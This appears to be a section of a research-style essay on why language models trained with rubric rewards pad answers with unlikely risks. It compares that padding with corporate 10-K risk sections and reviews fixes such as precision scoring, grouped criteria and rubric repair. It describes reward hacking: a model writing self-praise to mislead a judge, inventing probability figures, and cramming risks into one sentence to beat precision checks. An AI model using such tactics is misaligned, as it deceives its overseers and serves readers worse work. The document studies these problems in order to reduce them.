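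Suppose the toolmaker's lawyers see a 1 in 2,000 chance that leaving out a warning about floods will cost the company $10 million in a lawsuit. The warning is then worth $5,000 on average. If a warning costs $1,000 to write, the company should include one for any risk with the same potential loss and a chance above 1 in 10,000. A model trained on a hidden rubric has much the same reason to list unlikely risks.

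Courts seem to strengthen the incentive, since they have been less likely to find that a risk section gave inadequate legal protection when it was longer and less specific. Habit also contributes. In *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Disclosure Reform and Shareholder Proposal Policy*, Atkins (2026) describes companies that are reluctant to delete old warnings, or that include a risk simply because a competitor's report does. He is campaigning for lighter disclosure rules, so his account is not neutral.

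A company can still get into trouble for the warnings it includes. According to Gibson Dunn's *Observations and Considerations on 2025 Form 10-Ks*, investors increasingly sue over warnings that describe a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. If the toolmaker's customer is already testing a rival's tools, "our customers may consider other suppliers" could mislead investors. These lawsuits are about misleading warnings rather than long lists, so a company can still safely include a true but useless sentence about floods.

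### Ready material for a memo

A model writing about the toolmaker can find the public text of Item 1A in seconds. Each risk has its own caption, so the model could copy 20 captions into a memo without analysing any of the risks. It could also cite the filing for each one, and a judge checking for evidence would find a passage to quote.

The filing may also help the model predict the criteria on a hidden rubric. The people and models that write reference reports use the same filings, so a risk in Item 1A probably has a better than average chance of becoming a criterion. This is an inference, and no study seems to have measured how much of the risk section in AI-written memos comes from filings.

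Item 1A requires companies to describe their risks, but not to estimate how likely they are or how much damage they would do. It therefore rarely gives the model the estimates an investor needs most. A memo writer still has to work out what the toolmaker would be worth without its big customer.

### How the reports grew

*The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) covers 75,991 annual reports from 10,452 companies. The median report grew from 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013. Companies also used more boilerplate (standard wording that would suit many companies), repeated more text within each report and reused more from the year before. They referred less often to particular people, places, dates and amounts.

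The researchers identified the subjects of the added text using a statistical method that infers topics from words that tend to appear together. It found 150 topics in the reports, and three accounted for virtually all of the growth: risk factors, companies' internal financial controls, and the estimated value of assets. Each grew sharply when a new requirement took effect. Risk sections grew by more than 50% between 2006 and 2014, while other sections grew by about 10%.

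Companies wrote more even when a disclosure requirement had little relevance to them, and that text often contained especially large amounts of boilerplate. Similarly, a model that has learned to mention currency risk routinely would include it in a memo on a company that sells only in its home country.

Changes in companies' litigation risk, size and complexity explained little of the growth in length, which complicates the explanation based on lawsuits. The growth followed new requirements more closely than the danger of a lawsuit, though a constant fear of being sued could still make companies respond to each requirement at length.

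Dyer and colleagues also caution that they measured features of the text, not its usefulness to investors. In a published response, Miller (2017) advises readers not to draw strong conclusions from any single finding in such a broad study.

### Long lists can still carry information

A risk section can be full of boilerplate and still reveal something about the company. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*, counted risk-related words in Item 1A. Riskier companies disclosed more, and they wrote more about the types of risk they faced. Companies with a lot of debt, for example, wrote more about debt. Companies that used more risk words had more volatile share prices afterwards, even after the researchers accounted for past volatility.

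Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, asked whether it also matters how specific the text is. They used software to find names, amounts and dates, and calculated

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{number of specific names, amounts and dates}}{\text{number of words in the risk section}}$$

One example is "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply." It contains two names in nine words, so it scores 0.22. A version that mentions only a "geographic segment" and a "supplier" scores 0. Accounting students rated a sample of risk sections by hand, and their ratings closely matched the software's.

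The researchers then measured how far each company's share price moved, in either direction, in the three days around the report's publication. Prices moved more and investors traded more when the risk section was more specific, even after the researchers controlled for the number of risk words.

Hope and colleagues tested whether companies that write specifically are just the kind whose reports always move the share price. They compared each company's specificity score from its 2006 report with market reactions from 2001 to 2004, before Item 1A existed. They found no relationship, which makes this a less likely explanation for the original effect. That effect appeared only among companies that had little to lose by revealing details to competitors.

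Specific text also seemed to help analysts. Since 2007, Morgan Stanley has required its analysts to publish an optimistic and a pessimistic valuation alongside their main one. The toolmaker's $125 and $75 would be one such pair. If analysts judge risk well, a wider gap between the two should be followed by a bigger surprise in the share price over the next year. This was true only for companies with more specific risk sections.

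The two studies are compatible. The amount of text about risk helps investors compare companies because riskier companies write more, but investors learn more about the risks themselves from specific details.

If a trained model lists about 20 risks in every company's memo, readers can no longer tell from the list's length which companies are riskier. That would make the padded list less informative than the filings it came from.

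Using the specificity formula as a training reward would also be unwise. It has an advantage over the usual rubric reward, because generic padding lowers the score. But the sentence "a flood in Dayton, Ohio, on 12 March could cost us $40,000" would score very well, even though it would not change anyone's decision to buy the toolmaker's shares.

### The SEC's attempt to shorten the lists

In 2020 the SEC changed the rule to make risk sections shorter and less generic. It made three main changes:

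- Companies have to disclose "material" risks instead of the "most significant" ones.
- If the section is longer than 15 pages, the company has to add a summary of at most two pages near the front of the report.
- Companies have to organise their risks under headings and put any generic ones last, under "General Risk Factors".

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In the 1976 case that set this standard, Justice Thurgood Marshall warned against burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". But the new wording, "material", may not be stricter than the old "most significant", which at least implies a ranking, because thirty-two risks can all be material. The SEC also did not require companies to put their biggest risks first, so the toolmaker could still list its big customer at number 14.

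In *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (2024), Kingsley, Solomon and Jaconi tracked 434 S&P 500 companies for four years after the change. Kingsley and Jaconi added a fifth year for 427 companies.

| Annual report | Average pages | Average number of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 12.2 | Just under 31 |
| First year after | 13.3 | Just over 31 |
| Second year | 13.6 | Just under 31.4 |
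| Third year | 13.6 | 31.5 |
| Fourth year | 13.7 | 31.5 |
| Fifth year | 14.3 | 32 |

The number of pages rose by 17% but the number of risks by only about 3%, so most of the added length came from writing more about each risk. Some of the extra text may be useful detail, but the researchers advise companies to avoid boilerplate and write shorter sentences.

These figures show that the sections did not get shorter under the rule, but they don't show that the rule made them longer. The first reports under the new rule came out during the pandemic, and Kingsley and colleagues attribute some of the early growth to new warnings about COVID-19 and climate change. Without the rule, the sections might have grown even more.

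The 15-page threshold had a limited effect. About 22% of the companies included a summary in the first year and 28% in the fifth. Atkins says some companies may have cut their sections to fewer than 15 pages, but many more kept the full text and added a summary at the top. The summary helps a reader who has time for only two pages, though it makes the whole document longer.

Nearly a third of the companies used the "General Risk Factors" heading, and they listed about five risks under it on average. The most common included natural disasters, the economy and the difficulty of recruiting staff. The other companies may have had no generic risks, or they may have presented generic risks as specific. They had a legal reason to do so, because a court might not treat a warning as "meaningful" if the company itself had called it generic.

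### Long lists that rarely change

Kingsley and Jaconi also checked whether companies updated their lists when conditions changed. The rules require companies to update the list in a quarterly report if a risk has changed materially. The researchers looked at the first quarterly reports filed after April 2, 2025, during a period of major changes in American tariffs. Of the 427 companies, 333 reported no changes to their risks. Of the 94 that reported changes, 81 changed or added a risk that mentioned trade policy.

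Some of the 333 may have been unaffected by tariffs, or may have covered them in a recent annual report. Others may have seen no need for an update because they had already written a sentence like "changes in trade policy could harm our business," which is broad enough to cover any tariff. That sentence may still help in court, but investors can't learn from it what the new tariff will cost.

### Ideas for another reform

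In January 2026, the SEC asked the public how to refocus its disclosure rules on material information. Atkins has since raised several ideas that would affect Item 1A.

One option is a shared list of risks that apply to most companies, such as natural disasters and new legislation, published separately from the annual report. Companies would refer to the list and write only about their own particular risks. An investment fund could also keep one page of risks common to all shares, so that analysts and models would not repeat them in their memos.

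Atkins has also suggested protecting companies from liability if they fail to warn about publicised events likely to affect most companies. The toolmaker would then have less reason to warn about a recession, though it would still want to mention a flood at its own plant. This is the most direct response to the problem because it reduces the legal risk of leaving something out.

In July 2026, Atkins discussed a third idea, letting companies omit any immaterial item that the disclosure rules would otherwise require. He acknowledged that this would work only if companies chose to omit those items. Item 1A already requires companies to disclose only material risks, which suggests that permission alone may not shorten the list.

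The SEC has not yet proposed any of this as a rule for risk sections. Its November 2026 proposal covers executive pay, and Holland & Knight's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul Of Executive Compensation Disclosure* (2026) reports that changes to the risk requirements are to follow. A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026) notes that the SEC has not proposed meaningful reform of securities lawsuits either.

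### How far the comparison with training goes

A company's lawyers and a model in training both have to write without information about which items will count. Both can add an item with little or no downside, and both tend to use text that fits almost any case. Companies used boilerplate, and the models trained on medical rubrics used safety disclaimers.

However, Item 1A is also meant to protect the company that writes it. A long risk list can help the company win a lawsuit even if no investor reads it. A fund's in-house memo doesn't serve this second purpose, so padding there is harder to justify.

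Companies also have a reason to be vague, because naming a customer or the terms of a contract can help a competitor. Hope and colleagues found that companies with more to lose from such disclosures wrote less specifically. A model that works from public documents has no secrets to reveal, so its memos could be more specific than the filings if its training rewards the extra analysis.

A model's habits can also change much faster than a company's, because a model gets a score for every memo it writes in training, while a company may go years without a lawsuit that tests its warnings.

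The SEC controls only part of what shapes a risk section. In 2020 it asked companies for shorter, less generic text, but the penalty for leaving out a risk still depended largely on lawsuits. A developer who tells a model to be concise but still rewards it for every risk it mentions would be repeating that approach. Unlike the SEC, the developer can change the incentive directly.

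## Which penalties and scoring changes reduce padding

A developer can penalize length, deduct points for unsupported items, or give credit for mentioning an item only when the memo also analyzes it. Researchers have tested versions of all three, mostly in medicine, and some work much better than others.

### The toolmaker memos under three new rules

Memo B scored 0.67 and memo A scored 0.61 under the weighted sum. Each rule in the table puts memo A ahead, at least until the policy adapts.

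| Rule added to the weighted sum | Memo A | Memo B | Memo B after gaming the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.61 | 0.67 | |
| Subtract 0.02 per 100 words above 1,500 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Subtract one point per unsupported risk | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| Count risk mentions only if the memo sizes the contract loss | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.85 |

Memo B is 2,500 words over the limit, so the first rule lowers its score by 0.50. The second rule removes 20 of its 36 points because the memo gives no evidence for any of its 20 risks. The third removes all 24 points for naming risks because the memo never works out what losing the contract would cost. Memo A is within the limit, gives evidence for its three risks and works out the loss, so its score doesn't change.

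A model could get around each rule. It could fit the same lists into 1,500 words, or write "5% chance, $2 a share" after each risk, which looks like support but may be invented. Under the third rule, one made-up estimate of the contract loss would restore the 24 points and earn the 10 points for sizing the loss. If the judge accepted the estimate, memo B would have 46 of the 54 points and easily beat memo A.

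Combining all three rules would not solve this, because a 1,500-word memo with an invented figure for every risk would still score 0.85.

### Length penalties

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the most direct test of length. Halving the maximum answer length during training, from 8,192 to 4,096 tokens, made answers 42% shorter. Appropriateness, which measures whether a medical answer gets the main decision right, was 54.1 before training, 26.0 after training with the longer limit, and 27.1 after training with the shorter one. The 1.1-point difference between the two limits is smaller than the variation between training runs.

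Rubric coverage fell from 32.1 to 30.4, so the model left out some useful content without making the main advice any clearer. But the shorter answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained model's 3,000, so a much tighter limit might have worked better.

A per-word penalty may not deter lists. On the toolmaker's 54-point rubric, a penalty of 0.02 per 100 words is about 1.1 points. A one-sentence risk of 20 words therefore loses 0.22 points, while naming a risk on the rubric earns 3 points if the judge gives credit, which it does 90% of the time in the earlier example. Listing a risk raises the expected score if the risk has more than an 8% chance of being on the rubric. A 100-word analysis of the same risk loses five times as many points as the bare mention, so the penalty favors cutting explanations before cutting the list.

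Length penalties prevent runaway growth in answer length. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compares three rewards for a model that answers questions about sound. With a rubric reward and no length penalty, the answers grew without limit. When the reward depended only on the final answer, they shrank to almost nothing. With both the rubric and the penalty, their length stayed stable.

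Evaluators have also begun to correct for length when they compare finished models. HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark built from clinicians' conversations with AI, penalises longer answers, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. It is hard to decide how large the correction should be.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tried to estimate how answer length affects scores. Two models gave concise, default and detailed answers to 406 clinical cases. From the concise to the detailed setting, the median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters for one model and from about 820 to 2,500 for the other, and both models' scores rose with length. The researchers used this relationship to adjust the scores of ten models, but caution that the adjustment doesn't remove the effect of length, partly because they measured it in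 only two models. Such an adjustment would also penalize a model that uses its extra words well as much as one that pads.

A rubric reward can also shorten answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), a model trained on a rubric-based reward for health questions wrote final answers averaging 364 tokens, compared with 683 for the original model and 425 for a model trained on human-written rubrics. The researchers warn that shorter answers don't rule out shortcuts. In an investment memo, for example, a model could still list 15 risks in 300 words without making an argument.

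### Criteria that penalise padding

Another approach is to add criteria that an answer fails if it contains something undesirable. He, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *AdvancedIF* when they trained Llama 4 Maverick at Meta to follow complicated instructions. Early in training, the model learned to write sentences such as "all instructions are followed" to mislead the judge. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric, which required the answer to be free of odd additions, such as long self-evaluations, and to be complete, with no last sentence cut off.

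They report that the two criteria fixed the problem, and that the odd additions and overlong answers came back when the criteria weren't used, but they give only examples, no measurements. Self-praise is also easier to spot than a useless risk, because a judge can recognise it without knowing anything about the company.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) report figures on padding itself in *Eat Your Precision*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same kind of medical prompts as Mahmoud and colleagues used, and added two general criteria to every rubric. The first required every part of the answer to be needed, "with nothing repeated, padded, tangential", and the second required every claim to be correct.

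The change had little effect. The average answer shrank from 9,195 to 8,457 characters. A separate judge, GPT-5.4, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's on 4.3% of prompts, up from 3.1%. On HealthBench, that rate rose from 7.1% to 18.5%, but the untrained model still usually won. Giving more weight to the absence-based criteria already in the rubrics raised the first preference rate to 8.5% but lowered the HealthBench rate to 6.3%.

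A yes-or-no criterion for the whole answer may be too coarse. A memo with one useless risk fails, and adding 19 more doesn't lower its score further. If all 16 memos in a group contain some padding, they all fail, and the criterion has no effect on the update.

The extra criterion in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* worked better, perhaps because it carried a large share of the total weight. But the researchers' checks suggest that the judge applied it largely as a test of length. The judge failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers on this criterion. Adding rubric terms to those answers raised the failure rate to 81.7%, while deleting the most important sentence raised it only to 57.1%. A stronger model reviewed a sample of the untrained model's failed answers and rated 52.0% of the failures unjustified. In a memo, such a criterion could penalize a long but necessary analysis of the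 contract.

A penalty for each item, such as the one-point deduction for unsupported risks, avoids that bluntness. Another option is to cap the number of risks that can earn credit. If the rubric gave credit only for the first five risks in a memo, memo B could earn at most 15 points for risks and 27 in total, for a score of 0.50. It would get nothing for the contract risk it lists 14th, so the cap would also reward putting important risks first. However, a model could list five risks even for a company with only two serious ones, much as *Trading-R1*'s target range encourages a fixed number of bullet points.

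A developer can also shorten the rubric. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics and rewards it when a rubric gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. The shortest successful rubric earns 1.1 instead of 1, provided the successful rubrics average at least five criteria. A shorter rubric has fewer minor items that can earn a memo credit, but it doesn't limit how many the memo lists.

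### Scoring precision as well as recall

Ryu and colleagues' main proposal, called FORK, supplies the precision term that the usual reward lacks. It works in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into units of roughly one sentence each and discards headings and greetings.
2. The judge decides which sentences help to meet each criterion. Every criterion has one credit, which those sentences share equally. If five sentences all address competition, each gets 0.2.
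3. The judge sets a minimum credit for the answer. Sentences below it count as unnecessary.
4. The judge checks separately whether each sentence is factually correct.

Precision $P$ is the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. Recall $R$ is the usual weighted rubric score. The reward combines them as

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This score is the harmonic mean of the two numbers, so it stays low if either one is low. A model therefore can't make up for a page of useless sentences by naming a few more risks.

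The table gives the results on medical prompts.

| Reward used in training | Recall | Precision | Judge prefers trained model | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | | 2,432 |
| Weighted sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| Precision and recall | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

FORK kept about three-quarters of the gain in recall while making the answers much shorter. A version that gave slightly more weight to recall kept the full gain, with recall of 35.8 and precision of 49.0. The judge preferred the trained model on 61.5% of science prompts, up from 38.6% with the weighted sum.

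The judge's instructions, which Ryu and colleagues took from Mahmoud and colleagues' study, favour concise answers. With different instructions, the judge preferred FORK's answers even more often, on 84.8% of the medical prompts. The result therefore doesn't depend on one wording, though doctors did not make these comparisons.

The third row of the table shows a simpler alternative, a reward for which the judge compared each new answer with one from the untrained model and considered coverage, necessity and accuracy together. It worked almost as well as FORK by the judge's preference, but its answers covered less of the rubric. It might be sufficient for a fund that wants short memos and cares little about completeness.

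Counting each risk, catalyst, method and piece of analysis as one sentence gives a rough estimate of how FORK would score the toolmaker memos. All eight of memo A's items are on the rubric, so its precision is 1 and its combined score is 0.76. Only 14 of memo B's 34 items are on the rubric, so its precision is 0.41 and its combined score is 0.51. Appending memo B to memo A used to produce a perfect 1, but now gives 0.62. This is lower than memo A's score alone, so its author no longer has a reason to append memo B.

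The reward also changes which risks are worth guessing. If all items count equally, adding a risk raises the expected score only when its chance of being on the rubric is more than half the memo's current score. This threshold rises as the memo improves, from 25% at a score of 0.5 to 40% at 0.8.

FORK has a weakness that matters for memos: it counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps satisfy the rubric. Ryu and colleagues tested their method by deleting sentences from 40 answers, starting with those it had marked as unnecessary, and could delete 40% of the sentences with almost no loss of recall. This shows that the rubric didn't require those sentences, but a reader might have needed them. If a toolmaker's uninsured plant stands on a flood plain and the rubric's writer didn't know, a warning about the flood risk would lower the memo's precision.

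The other weakness is that precision is measured by sentence. A model could put all 20 risks into one long sentence, the catalysts into another and the valuation methods into a third. Each sentence would address several criteria and count as necessary. Memo B would then have a precision of 1 and a combined score of 0.80, ahead of memo A. Splitting the text into individual claims would make this harder.

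### Paying only for complete groups

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes ProRubric, which keeps the content of the criteria but changes how they earn points. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of the task. The reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k W_k \prod_{i \in k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

$q_i$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 if not, and $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$. Because the formula multiplies the $q_i$ within a group, one failed criterion reduces the group's score to zero. In practice, the language model rewrites each group as a short description, and the judge gives one verdict per group.

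One prompt in the training data comes from a person with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points. ProRubric turns them into four groups: recognising an emergency (59 points), explaining the possible causes (118), describing the tests to expect (36) and communicating clearly (20). Each group's description ends with a failure clause, a condition that voids the group regardless of the rest of the answer. For example, the emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

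Suppose a memo rubric groups an easy step, naming the big contract (3 points), with a harder one, sizing its loss (10 points), and awards the 13 points only when a memo does both. If the policy sizes the loss in only 5% of its memos, naming the contract adds 0.65 points on average instead of 3. When a memo already names the contract, sizing the loss adds 13 points instead of 10.

The editing test showed this effect before any training. Naming an item without analysing it added 7.3 points under the original criteria, −0.3 when those criteria were grouped, and 2.2 under full ProRubric. With the failure clauses, an unnecessary high-risk test lowered the score by 5.8 points.

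The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with many versions of the reward.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 | 11,500 |
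| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Original criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |

ProRubric raised appropriateness by 10.8 points over the weighted sum and also improved coverage. With the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness was 45.8 instead of 29.5.

The other rows suggest that strict all-or-nothing groups are not essential. Partial credit for each group worked about as well, as did a single overall score, which requires no new rubrics. In each of these versions, no criterion earns points by itself. Using a single group also matched ProRubric on appropriateness, but in about two-thirds of the sets of answers, every answer then received the same reward, which left the model less to learn from.

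For a developer, the overall score is the cheapest change to try first, though it is harder to audit.

He et al. found a clearer advantage for strict rewards in instruction following. A model rewarded only for meeting every criterion scored 58.1 on their benchmark, compared with 53.6 for a model rewarded for the share it met. The benchmark counts an answer only if it meets every criterion, which favours the strict reward. The result may not carry over to risk lists, because users usually want all their instructions followed but investors don't want a memo to include every risk on a checklist.

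### What grouping leaves unsolved

Even with ProRubric, the trained model scored 17.3 points lower on appropriateness than the cautious untrained model. Two judges who saw no rubric disagreed about whether training had helped. With ties and inconsistent verdicts excluded, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 33.1% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80.2%.

One reason for the gap is that ProRubric still adds up points across groups. A model can fail the group about emergencies and still earn points for explaining causes, so adding material can still raise its score. Deleting the key recommendation from an answer lowered the ProRubric reward by only 2.2 points, compared with a one-point change from rewording.

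When the researchers limited every model to 2,048 tokens per answer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the ProRubric model's answers to the weighted-sum model's in 83% of the medical comparisons that had a clear winner and 79% of the scientific ones, so length alone doesn't explain the results. The ProRubric model's reply to "My baby has a fever" met both of the physicians' criteria, but at 5,277 characters it was still long for a worried parent.

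Grouping could make memos worse if the groups follow a template's headings. Suppose a rubric's writer puts all eight risk mentions in one group called "Risks". Memo A names only three, so it loses its 9 points and its score falls to 0.44, while Memo B names all eight and keeps its score of 0.67. The groups need to follow the argument, with the contract, the size of the loss and the effect on the recommendation in one group.

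A rubric can also make one criterion a condition for others, as the toolmaker rule does when it counts risk mentions only if the memo estimates the contract loss. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a method by Lv and colleagues (2026) that does this with a graph of which criteria depend on others. An answer that misses an earlier step gets no credit for the later steps that depend on it. This is more precise than grouping, since memo A wouldn't have to name all eight risks. But someone has to mark the links for every rubric, and a false estimate at the first step would still qualify the memo for credit on the later ones.

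### Reweighting and staying close to the original model

Changing the weights, which seems like a simpler way to favour analysis over mentions, did not raise appropriateness in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. The paper tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed the weight from formatting and duplicate criteria, and turned criteria for needless tests into penalties. Appropriateness was 25.3 with these changes and 26.0 without them.

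On the toolmaker's rubric, tripling the 10 and 8 points for analysis would put memo A ahead of memo B, 69 points to 36. But the extra weight has no effect on groups in which no memo estimates the size of the loss, so reweighting can rank two finished memos correctly and still fail in training. It should work better for a model that already gets the analysis right some of the time.

Developers can also add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the trained model's word choices move away from the original model's. The main runs didn't use one. With a strong penalty, the weighted sum produced an appropriateness of 49.3 and answers of 4,100 characters. Coverage was only 28.4, barely above the untrained model's 26.6, because the penalty prevented most of the learning along with most of the harm. Weaker penalties reduced coverage without restoring appropriateness.

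Combining ProRubric with a moderate KL penalty did better than that, with appropriateness at 48.0, coverage at 30.5 and an average length of 4,900 characters. The model kept about half of ProRubric's gain in coverage and lost 6 points of appropriateness instead of 17. A developer who worries more about buried advice than missing details might choose this version.

### Hiding part of the rubric

A model may also learn to exploit a rubric because the same criteria earn points at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore removed a random part of each rubric whenever they calculated the reward. They scored all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so that the scores were comparable, and made a new selection the next time the prompt came up.

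The researchers scored the answers with two judges, the one used in training and a stronger one that did not affect the reward. In medicine, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2 around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising. Between steps 400 and 600, the stronger judge's score averaged 28.2 with the full rubric and 30.1 with half of the criteria hidden. In science, the corresponding averages were 50.4 and 57.4.

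Hiding criteria barely raised the medical model's best score, but it slowed the later decline. A developer who checked regularly with a strong judge and stopped training at step 240 would have done at least as well in medicine. Hiding 60% of the criteria lowered the average by half a point.

Hiding criteria at random works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria all cover competition and each has an independent 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. Hiding similar criteria as a group raises this to 50%, and doing so improved the results in both fields and at every model size.

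The same team tested a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which a group of answers differs most. It averaged 27.0 in medicine, worse than using no remedy. The method may give extra weight to the criteria that the model is learning to exploit.

Hiding scoring criteria at random probably wouldn't shorten a list of risks. Every criterion is equally likely to be hidden, so the same memo still wins on average. Hiding criteria only adds noise to the scores, and that noise affects a long list less than a single piece of analysis. With half the criteria hidden, eight mentions worth 3 points each earn 12 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. Estimating the size of the contract loss, worth 10 points, earns either 10 or nothing.

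The experiment's results were better than this calculation suggests, since the largest gains in science were on criteria that required comparisons, limitations and impact. But both judges graded against rubrics, so their scores measure how much credit the answers deserved, not how much padding they contained.

### Repairing the rubric

A developer can look for what the rubric has missed instead of hiding criteria. OnlineRubrics, a 2025 method, does this during training. At each step, a language model compares the current policy's answers with those of a control model and adds criteria for differences the rubric doesn't cover.

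In Ryu and colleagues' medical test, OnlineRubrics had the highest recall of any method, 38.7. The judge preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 10.6% of prompts, compared with 3.1% for the fixed rubric. The answers were only 5% shorter. The new criteria seem to have given the model more to include but little reason to leave anything out.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repairs the rubric before training starts. One language model tries to write a bad answer that meets every criterion. If a separate judge confirms that the answer has a serious defect, another model revises the rubric until the answer no longer gets full marks. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

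The repaired rubrics were 77.1% accurate at identifying the better of two answers, compared with 74.0% for the next best method. On one benchmark, the number of criteria rose only from 4.4 to 4.7, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them. Accuracy was only 71.7% when a model was asked to describe possible defects without writing the bad answer.

The researchers also trained three small models on 2,000 chat prompts, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B had a slightly higher win rate with the rubrics from *Chasing the Tail* (40.0%) than with the repaired rubrics (39.6%). After a correction for length, the repaired rubrics were ahead, 33.6% to 31.9%. This is indirect evidence that the repaired rubrics encouraged less padding, since the researchers didn't measure padding itself.

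In the toolmaker example, the attacking model could submit the 5,400-word combination of both memos, which scores 54 out of 54. If the judge classed burying the contract among 20 risks as a serious defect, the repair might add a criterion requiring the memo to open with the contract. Memo B alone would not trigger a repair, because it scores only 36 points and the method applies only to answers with full marks. The method also relies on the judge to recognise a long list as a defect, and a judge that prefers completeness, as DeepSeek-V4-Pro did in science, might not flag the list.

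### Criteria that later events settle

When a memo is written, a judge can check a quotation against its source and a program can recalculate a valuation, but neither can check whether the toolmaker's customer has a 20% chance of leaving. Later events provide some evidence, so scoring the memo's probabilities against them is one way to discourage invented ones.

FinanceGym has criteria of this kind, but they still favour a long list of possible events. A better reward would compare the memo's probability with a baseline, such as how often similar contracts end or what the share price implies:

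$$g = (b - o)^2 - (p - o)^2$$

Here $p$ is the memo's probability, $b$ is the baseline, and $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The squared error is called the Brier score, and forecasters get the best expected result by stating the probability they believe.

For the toolmaker, the market price implied a 50% chance of renewal, and memo A's valuation implied 80%. The memo gains 0.21 if the customer renews and loses 0.39 if the customer leaves, which averages to a gain of 0.09 if 80% is the right probability. Repeating a generic risk at its usual rate gains nothing, so there is no reason to add it. Inventing a 30% chance for something that happens 5% of the time loses 0.06 on average.

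Developers have trained models on later outcomes, but no known example clearly scores individual risks against later events. *Trading-R1* bases part of its reward on later returns, but that part scores the trading decision, not the individual risks. Xiao and colleagues produced their training tasks by the same process as FinanceGym, but they don't say whether the training criteria included later events. Their model's scores barely changed, so the experiment provides little evidence for or against the approach.

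Waiting nine months for each contract decision would make such a reward too slow to use, so developers would have to rely on past cases, and a model may already know from its training data how those ended. Restricting its searches to older articles doesn't remove that knowledge. Rare risks would also be hard to score, because a flood with a 0.5% chance would occur for about one in 200 memos, too seldom to tell a careful estimate from a careless one.

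The policy could also choose events that are easy to predict but unimportant, such as a small move in exchange rates. Weighting each forecast by the event's effect on the valuation would help, but the policy could then exaggerate that effect. For example, if a memo says that losing a contract would cut the valuation by $50 a share and the customer renews, nobody will find out whether the estimate was right.
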